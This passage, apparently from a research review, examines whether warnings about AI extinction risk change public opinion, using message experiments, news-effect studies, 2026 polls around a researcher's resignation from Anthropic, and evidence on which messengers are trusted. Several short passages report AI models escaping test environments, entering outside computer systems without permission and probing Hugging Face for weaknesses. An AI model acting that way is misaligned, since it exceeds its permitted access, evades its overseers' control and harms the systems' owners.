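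2. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development unrealistic.
3. People engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child.

As evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. That October, they also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each participant did this 15 times, seeing every message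 about three times on average.

Of the themes, jobs scored highest and children also scored well, while existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the six themes against each other, but it can't show how many people any of them would bring onto the streets. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

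*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for the argument, since Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list it among the productions that roused the public. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Their reply implies that the main obstacle is lack of experience rather than fear of death. If so, warnings about AI may become more effective as real incidents accumulate, such as the 2026 episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

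Other evidence contradicts the claim that people dismiss warnings of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took the danger more seriously after reading about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change among people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after it, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

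These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. Still, none of the newcomers lowered their estimates, though they were free to reject the book's message.

The claim that belief does not lead to action has held up better. In Jain's poll of May and June 2026, far more voters thought extinction likely than ranked AI among their top issues. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, although many people expect it to transform work. To find out why, they ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that examined what people know about AI and automation and what economic effects they expect. If expecting disruption at work has not yet caused much political conflict, persuading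 people that AI threatens jobs may not be enough to make them act either.

In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The argument it recommended combines the themes, moving from present harms to future catastrophe, and it worked with all four groups. This suggests that people will listen to a warning of catastrophe if something familiar comes first. But the dials measured only reactions to the messages, and Brauner and colleagues' results show that the effect on opinions can be much weaker.

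The best message may also depend on the audience. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, agrees that talking about extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure. But it also credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with using extinction risk to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. A legislator who spends an hour with a campaigner is more like the Harvard audience than like someone who sees a slogan.

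The evidence supports a narrower claim than Trippenbach and colleagues make. Extinction seems to be a poor opening message for most people, but the evidence doesn't show that it is useless. Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote before Coxon's warning spread in September 2026. A better test would randomly assign people to receive a message about extinction, one about jobs, or none, and then count how many write to their representative.

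### News stories and public discussion

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) randomised real news, which avoided the artificial setting of a survey experiment. The study covered 11 policy areas, including immigration, climate, abortion and jobs, but not AI. It is still the best evidence that news coverage causes public discussion rather than merely following it.

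King and colleagues spent almost five years persuading news outlets, most of them small, to take part. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on the same subject, such as what Uber drivers think about driverless cars. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, chose at random which week the articles would appear, and used the other week for comparison. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

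On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts in the wider policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, Americans wrote an average of 13,166 extra posts, about 63% of a normal day's total or 10% of a normal week's. More people posted, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting more often. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and had disappeared by about the sixth day.

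The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. People who already held that view may have become more likely to post, so the shift does not show that the articles persuaded anyone.

If three small outlets can start this much discussion, a story on every front page could presumably start far more. But the researchers chose quiet weeks, and a story about AI in a busy week would have to compete with other news. People who post about politics also differ from the public as a whole. A burst of AI coverage will probably produce a burst of discussion, which may fade within a week even if some opinions stay changed for longer.

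### From one reader to a national poll

An effect on readers has to pass through two filters before it appears in national opinion. Some people never see the story, and some of those who do will forget it. A simple formula combines the three quantities:

**national change = share of people exposed × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts**

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of adults read a story about extinction risk, that reading it raises the share of worried readers by 8 percentage points, and that a quarter of this effect remains after two months. The share of all adults who are worried would rise by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points at first, and after two months it would be 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8 points above its original level.

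Pollsters would almost certainly miss a change of 0.8 points. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four points through sampling error alone, and each would need roughly 30,000 people to bring that error down to 0.8 points. AI news could therefore have a real effect on readers even if polls show no change.

By the same formula, if national worry were still 10 points higher after two months and the other two numbers stayed the same, the story would have to raise worry among its readers by 100 points. That could happen only if none of them were worried before reading it and all of them were afterward. A lasting 10-point rise in national worry would therefore need many stories, or causes besides the news.

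The next table varies the example. All of its numbers are invented too.

| Invented case | Share exposed | Effect per person | Share that lasts | National change after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One story | 40% | 8 points | 25% | 0.8 points |
| One story that almost everyone sees | 80% | 8 points | 25% | 1.6 points |
| Four stories spread over two months | 40% | 15 points | 50% | 3.0 points |
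| Four stories, with rival messages | 40% | 5 points | 50% | 1.0 point |

Repetition can raise all three quantities. Later stories reach people who missed the first one and remind others of what they had forgotten. But four stories are unlikely to have four times the effect of one, because a person who is already worried can't become worried again. If each story adds half as much as the one before, as in the third row, the total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 points, and further stories could never raise it above 16.

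A news story affects a reader less when the reader also sees competing messages. Brewer and colleagues describe a "loudness hypothesis", in which the more frequent framing in the news tends to influence opinion more. Of the 2020 news items they examined, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as something that could get out of control. If the hypothesis is right, mostly hopeful coverage could cancel much of the effect of an alarming story, though the rise in negative coverage in 2026 would have made that less likely.

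The effect per person may also be smaller in real life than in an experiment, because people choose their news. Those who follow AI closely are the most likely to read another article about it, but they may have little left to learn, like the experts at Harvard. The people whose views would change most may never read it. But King and colleagues' results suggest that stories also reach people indirectly, through the posts and conversations they prompt, so a count of readers understates the share of people exposed.

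Rival messages can also reach different people. If half the public hears mainly that AI may kill everyone and the other half hears that this is a hoax, worry could rise by 5 points in the first group and fall by 5 in the second. The national average would not change, and pollsters would see the effect only if they reported the two groups separately.

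## Public opinion before and after the September 2026 resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best chance so far to test whether one warning can change national opinion. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The warning spread overnight, and at least five pollsters published results about AI within a month. But they had asked few of the same questions before the resignation, and other AI news in those weeks could have affected the answers.

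### The resignation and the days after it

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.

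Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure the labs are under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

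Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied on X the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, though some of Trump's allies still questioned his motives.

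Anthropic did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked for comment. By 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay asking the leading US AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The essay may have affected public opinion more than the resignation did, because people take stronger cues from three of the industry's best-known executives than from a researcher few had heard of.

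The story spread beyond X within a day. MPR News, a public radio network, published the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) on its website on the afternoon of 9 September. By 18 September, CBS News had polled Americans on whether AI will harm humans. People who never use X could therefore have heard about Coxon, but many of them would have heard about the proposed slowdown at the same time.

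### Why this post spread further than earlier ones

According to Lichtenberg's figures, Coxon's post drew more than 16 times as many views as Jan Leike's May 2024 post and about 100 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post. These ratios are rough because Sharma's figure covers the first 48 hours, Coxon's covers an unspecified number of days, and Leike's has no stated period.

Some reports also treated the number of views as the number of people reached. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, while Lichtenberg referred to 100 million views in one place and 100 million accounts in another. Someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views, and automated accounts can add more.

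Suppose, for illustration, that the people who saw the post saw it four times on average, and that half of them were American adults. The 100 million views would then come from 25 million people, including 12.5 million American adults, or about 5% of all American adults. If the post raised the share of them who were worried by 8 percentage points, the national share would rise by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If the resignation did change national opinion noticeably, most of the effect probably came through news coverage and conversation.

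Polls lend some support to Lichtenberg's view that anger about data centres explains most of the difference. Three trackers found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict projects they had once welcomed.

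Josh Marshall disagrees in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), where he treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two distinct forms of hostility to the same industry. If he is right, Coxon may have reached an audience that did not care much about electricity bills. The national figures that Lichtenberg and Marshall cite don't show whether the same people hold both views. A pollster could find out by asking the same respondents about both.

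The wording of the posts may also have mattered. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes criticizes OpenAI's priorities, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", which is alarming but vague. Coxon told readers that two named companies were risking their lives. Colleagues also publicly supported him within a day, and AI agents had recently done some of what earlier critics could only predict.

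Luck may also have contributed. Three posts are too few to tell how much each cause mattered. X could narrow down the causes by checking who shared Coxon's post first and whether those accounts had previously posted about data centres, AI safety or neither.

### The polls

Politico published the first widely reported poll, for which Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Landymore's headline described most Americans as "now" terrified, although one poll cannot show a change and a person who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified.

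Other results soon followed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre.

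For comparison, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about AI's effect on daily life in March, and YouGov (2026) asked about its effect on society a few days later. In late May, YouGov (2026) and the Economist asked about the pace of AI, just as Jain's poll for the online magazine The Argument began. The table puts the pollsters' exact words in quotation marks and paraphrases the rest.

| Interviews | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
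|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 8 September** | | | |
| Released 30 March 2026 | Quinnipiac, US adults | In daily life, will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good"? | 34% more good, 55% more harm |
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov, 1,099 US adult citizens | Will "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" be positive or negative? | 31% positive, 46% negative |
| 29 May–1 June | Economist/YouGov, US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 65% too quickly |
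| 29 May–3 June | The Argument, 3,008 registered US voters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| **After 8 September** | | | |
| 13–15 September | Politico/Public First, 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Released 18 September | CBS News, Americans | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
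| 18–21 September | Economist/YouGov, US adults | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac, US adults | In daily life, will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% more good, 53% more harm |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
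| Released 8 October | AP-NORC, Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |

A survey conducted before 8 September cannot show an effect of the resignation, even if the pollster publishes it later. A release date gives only the latest possible date for the interviews, so it is weaker evidence of when the survey took place than the interview dates.

Most of these results are not comparable with each other. The Argument's 27% is the share of registered voters who thought extinction likely, while Politico's 63%, from three months later, is the share of all adults who saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could belong to the second group and not the first, so the difference does not show that fear of extinction more than doubled in those three months.

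Questions about concern are even harder to interpret. A respondent may be "very concerned" because extinction seems likely, or because it would be so terrible that even a small chance is worrying. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" also makes agreement easy, since it refers to a possible threat to survival rather than to extinction itself.

### How much polls can differ by chance

Even when the wording is identical, two polls will rarely give exactly the same answer. For a simple random sample of 1,100 people divided equally on a question, the usual 95% margin of error is:

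**1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100) = 0.030, or about 3 percentage points**

A comparison between two polls contains the error of both. The margin for the difference is therefore larger:

**√(3.0² + 3.0²) = about 4.2 points**

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters weight the answers. If too few young men take part, for example, the answers of those who did count for more. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a "design effect" from weighting of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 US adults in summer 2026, which means the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. With the same design effect, the margin of error for a difference between two polls of 1,100 people would rise from 4.2 points to about 5.4.

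### What the repeated questions show

Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more good or harm in daily life offers the clearest comparison of opinion before and after the resignation. In March, 55% of respondents expected more harm than good, compared with 53% at the end of September. The share who expected more good was 34% both times. Quinnipiac described the result as little changed.

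A much larger change had happened earlier. The share who expected more harm rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over that year the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share who expected more good fell by four points, so much of the rise probably came from people who had been undecided. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that Americans, particularly young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

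Polls on the speed of AI development give another reason for caution. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll published by mid-May. By the end of that month the figure was 65%, although nothing comparable to Coxon's resignation had happened in between. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%, which gives no sign of a jump, though the comparison is imperfect because the pollster is different. If the figure had instead risen from 65% before the resignation to 71% after it, commentators would probably have credited Coxon with the rise.

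Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival, yet the balance of harm and good was unchanged. There are at least two possible explanations. People may have been just as concerned in March, since Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure. Or concern may have risen without affecting answers about harm and good, because that question is about the respondent's daily life rather than humanity's future. Someone might find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what its successors will do.

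The news may also have mainly alarmed people who already expected more harm than good from AI. Their fear would have increased without changing their answer to the question about daily life. Or some people may have turned against AI while others came to like it more, perhaps because they had started to use it more, which would have left the total unchanged.

The simplest explanation is the difference between daily life and humanity's future, because it requires no hidden changes. It also fits what people told Quinnipiac about the source of the danger. Even after weeks of news about AI escaping control, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

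People's expectations of whether AI would do more harm than good in their own lives did not change between the two Quinnipiac polls, although the hacking incidents, the resignation and the executives' call for a slowdown all happened in that time. Unless something else offset them, these events together had little effect on those expectations. They may still have affected how people saw the risk of extinction, but Quinnipiac would need to repeat its survival question to show a trend.

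### Concern about extinction since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, 43% were.

Concern appears to have fallen further by late 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted from 27 November to 3 December 2024, that used almost the same wording. It found that 36% were concerned, although 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were. The seven-point fall from November 2023 is larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. YouGov then recorded a rise between March 2025 and a later poll that year.

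Concern was lower at the end of 2024 than in April 2023, even though Hinton left Google and the Statement on AI Risk came out in between. It started to rise again more than a year before Coxon resigned. These figures do not fit the idea that famous warnings make people steadily more afraid. The warnings could have had a temporary effect that no poll captured, or they could have kept concern from falling further, but the polls would have detected a lasting rise that began in 2023.

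### The gap between left and right

The national trend combines a large rise in concern among liberals with almost no change among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the latest comparison, the figures were 61% and 44%.

The Politico poll shows a similar pattern among voters. Some 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They differed more on what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanting to pause development. In the Economist/YouGov poll a few days later, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

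At least part of the gap between Democrats and Republicans existed before the resignation. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the possibility that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults over the summer, finishing on 1 August, five weeks before Coxon's post. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest had fallen from 56% in late 2024 to 44% among Democrats and had risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

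Overall confidence stayed at about 46% in the Rutgers survey because opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans cancelled out. The two parties switched places, which the national average did not show.

The gap appears to be fairly recent. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant relationship between political views and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, but its measure combined 16 worries, so it could have missed a division over extinction. Trump's return to office and his support for the AI industry are a plausible cause, since people often adopt the views of their party's leaders. But conservatives did not become less concerned about extinction over the three years. If they were following Trump, his influence may have kept their concern from rising as liberals' did.

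None of these sources shows whether Coxon's resignation widened the gap. The 10-point difference between Harris and Trump voters in September is close to the nine-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on the technology question, but the two surveys asked different groups different questions. Before the resignation, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI, a much smaller gap than the one in their confidence.

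### British opinion

Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. Its article on opinion that week, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, linked the subject to a series of warnings, not just Coxon's.

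Britain is a useful comparison because American party leaders and disputes over data centres in Texas should matter less to people there. If worry rose by similar amounts in both countries in the same week, American politics would be a poor explanation. But a longer upward trend in Britain would not show that the resignation contributed. Testing for that would require a British poll from just before 8 September. Two days is also little time for a story on X to reach people who don't follow technology news.

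### Separating the resignation from other news

Coxon's warning came at the end of a summer of alarming AI news. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. According to the Associated Press, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

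In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg describes the letter as a response to the escape of two OpenAI models from a closed testing environment.

A difference between a poll in March and one in September would therefore combine the effects of the incidents, the letter and the resignation with any slower change in opinion. Even the Politico poll, which started five days after Coxon's post, came after Amodei's essay. On 16 September, the day after that poll ended, The Express Tribune published another story about OpenAI's agents, which had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. People who answered the later September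 polls may also have been reacting to that story.

These events also depended on each other. Coxon might have attracted less attention without the hacking incidents, and Amodei might not have written the essay when he did without the reaction to Coxon. It therefore makes more sense to ask how opinion changed after 8 September amid all these events than to ask what effect the resignation would have had in a year with no other AI news.

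### Comparing people interviewed just before and just after

Political scientists can estimate the effect of a surprise event, such as Coxon's resignation, if a survey was already under way when it happened. They compare the people interviewed before the event with those interviewed after it.

1. Find a survey with interviews from, say, 4 to 11 September that asked about the risk of extinction.
2. Put people interviewed before 8 September in one group and those interviewed from 9 September in the other, and leave out the day of the post.
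3. Check that the groups have a similar mix of ages, education and party support, and adjust for any differences.
4. Compare their answers on extinction, and also on a subject the event should not have affected, such as abortion. A difference there too would suggest that the groups were not alike to begin with.

The method works because respondents did not know the event was coming, so they could not choose their interview date to suit it. But people who answer a survey on the first day may differ from those who need several reminders, for example by following politics more closely or having more free time. The window also has to be short, because after 12 September the comparison would pick up the effect of Amodei's essay.

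Small samples are another problem. With 600 people on each side of the event, the margin of error for the difference is about 5.7 points, and weighting increases it. The Annenberg survey, for example, had 652 respondents between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July, with margins of 4.97 and 4.88 points. If a surprise had come between those two periods, only a difference of about seven points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The method can therefore rule out a very large effect of one news story, but it would miss most realistic ones.

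Interviewing the same people again usually measures change more precisely than polling a new sample. Each person's earlier answer serves as a baseline, so lasting differences between people no longer add to the error. If answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.7, the margin of error for the change between two weighted polls of 1,100 people falls from 5.4 points to about 3 when the same people answer both. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in the summer whom it had also questioned in February and March. But repeated interviews do not remove the effects of other news, and Annenberg's summer round ended seven weeks before Coxon's post.

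### Whether attention had faded by December

The available polls do not show whether public attention had faded by December. AP-NORC published its results a month after the resignation, and YouGov asked Americans about the effects of AI on society again on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections. These dates show that pollsters were still interested, but not whether the public was. The November question was worded almost the same as the one in YouGov's spring survey, but the spring question followed one about how people felt about advances in AI. The November question was a single daily question without that context, so the answers might not be comparable even if the wording were identical.

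Earlier experiments with real news suggest that discussion of a story can disappear within a week. If discussion of Coxon's post followed that pattern, the Politico poll took place as it was ending, and Quinnipiac published its results well after it had ended. New incidents and proposals could have kept AI in the news through the autumn even if the post had no lasting effect, so continued attention in December would not prove that Coxon caused it. Attention could also decline without people returning to their earlier opinions.

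Daily counts of news stories and online searches naming Coxon would show when attention to the resignation fell. Researchers would need to count stories and searches about AI in general separately, because AI could stay prominent after people had forgotten Coxon. These counts would not measure opinion, but they would help researchers choose which weeks to compare.

To isolate an effect on opinion, researchers would need to survey the same people in late August, in the days before Amodei's essay, and again in November or December. Both rounds would ask about extinction in the same words, and the second would also ask whether people had heard of the resignation, and where. People who had heard of it probably already followed AI news more closely, so researchers would have to compare changes in answers rather than the answers themselves. If worry rose by six points among those who had heard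 and by two points among similar people who had not, the resignation might account for the extra four. That estimate could still be too high, because people who heard about Coxon were also more likely to have heard other AI news that month.

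## Which messengers the public believes about AI risk

Dario Amodei had been warning about AI for years before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) credits Coxon, "a low-level Anthropic employee" of four months, with driving the national conversation. Timing probably explains some of the difference in their influence. Listeners also had different reasons to believe each man, since Amodei runs the company and Coxon had just quit.

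### Expertise, motive and political identity

A listener who can't check a warning can still ask what the speaker knows, what the speaker gains by giving it, and whether the speaker is on the listener's political side. The answers often conflict. The table lists reasons a listener might have to believe or doubt the speaker, not measured effects.

| Speaker | Expertise | Possible motive | Political identity |
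|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI lab | Sees unreleased models and internal tests | Advertising the product, or getting rules that hurt rivals | Varies with the person's donations and friends |
| Employee who resigned | Has seen one lab's work, sometimes briefly | Has given up pay, but may want attention or hold a grudge | Usually unknown until reporters look into it |
| Academic | Knows the science, but perhaps not the newest models | Sells no product, but may need grants | Weak, unless the subject is already partisan |
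| Politician | Mostly relies on other people's knowledge | Votes | Strong |
| Campaigner | Varies widely | Belief in the cause, and a need for donations | Depends on allies and funders |

Researchers have studied speakers' credibility since at least 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss compared trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) recounts that they also described a "sleeper effect", in which messages from untrustworthy sources become more credible over time because people forget where they heard them. Someone who dismisses a warning because it comes from a chief executive may remember only the warning a few months later. Tests that measure reactions within minutes could therefore overstate how much the speaker matters.

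### Engagious's tests of summer 2026

Engagious also tested the heads of AI companies as messengers in its dial tests with liberals and conservatives. It ran the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who commissioned the work. In its summary, it calls the optimistic script the "opposition" script, which suggests that the client wanted regulation.

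In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so conservatives' support did not depend on the executives persuading them.

In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how the OpenAI model escaped in the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers participants had earlier seen as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

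The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped, so the result does not show that a real incident always persuades better than a well-known speaker.

The tests also do not show why conservatives rejected the executives. Participants may have disliked Altman, or technology companies in general. Nor can the tests settle whether shared party loyalty is enough to make conservatives accept a messenger, because the script named Musk alongside two other executives and he had quarrelled publicly with Trump in 2025. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reports that Musk gave at least $276 million between July and October to help Republicans in the congressional elections, but most of that news came after the first round.

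Some conservative media have taken the same warnings seriously. The Blaze's *Tech elites warn 'reality itself' may not survive the AI revolution* treats Musk and Amodei as credible and complains that the world "scrolls past their warnings".

### Whom people say they trust

AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults in July and August what makes them likely to accept information on any subject. Forty-nine percent said they were extremely or very likely to accept it if scientists had verified it, compared with 17% for the media, 13% for a business and 12% for someone they agree with politically.

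If these figures are right, Yoshua Bengio should be a much better messenger than Altman, and a speaker's politics should hardly matter. But people may not notice, or may not want to admit, how much they follow their own side. Zaller's evidence that well-informed voters adopt unrelated opinions from party leaders is a reason to doubt the 12%.

Academics were also highly trusted in a survey about AI itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults. Respondents most trusted university AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. They also trusted independent technology journalists and researchers at non-profits.

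One in five respondents trusted none of these experts. That share rose to 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Because many of the most worried people trusted none of the experts, trust in experts is less likely to have been the source of their worry. The 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

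A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI but differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society. A Republican might therefore agree with a scientist's warning about AI and still distrust the scientist.

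The survey also grouped people by how much authority they think science should have. Of those who wanted it to have the least, 53% rated AI as highly risky, compared with 48% of those who wanted it to have the most, so people can worry about AI without wanting science to have much authority.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of US adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science causes unintended consequences. This belief may hurt AI researchers who promise benefits more than those who warn of harm, because the warnings confirm what listeners already suspect.

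Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology predicted opinions of climate science much better than it predicted opinions of AI science. Their panel ended before the worst of the dispute between Anthropic and Trump's allies, so this may have changed.

Company heads who ask for regulation face suspicion about their motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. Politicians may not be more credible messengers, since Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

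### Experiments that change only the speaker

In surveys about trust, people predict their own reactions. An experiment can test those reactions by changing only the name attached to a text. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some participants read that AI would help the environment and others that it would harm it, in a text attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

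Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The harmful message lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The hopeful message raised it by about 20 points with either speaker. The choice of speaker clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for fridges with AI, and that single result could easily be due to chance.

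This is good evidence that the content can matter far more than the speaker, but the two speakers were fairly similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on scientific expertise. Neither speaker had an obvious political side or a product to sell. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a Republican would react differently to Amodei and to Ted Cruz.

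Research on extinction warnings has used more varied speakers but has not kept the text the same. *Paper Summary*, a post about a study of Americans and Dutch people, lists among the study's materials a video of Musk, a CNN item about the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from Salon and Vox. In ten surveys of 50 people each, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the item. A percentage near the middle of that range has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the extremes. But Musk and Hawking said different things in different formats, and either difference could account for the gap.

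Mitts and Raviv's method, which varies content and source independently, would suit this question. Researchers could attribute the same paragraph about extinction to Amodei, Coxon, Bengio, Cruz or a campaigner, and compare how liberals and conservatives respond. They could also tell some participants that the speaker owned shares in a lab, which would separate the effect of motive from the effect of expertise.

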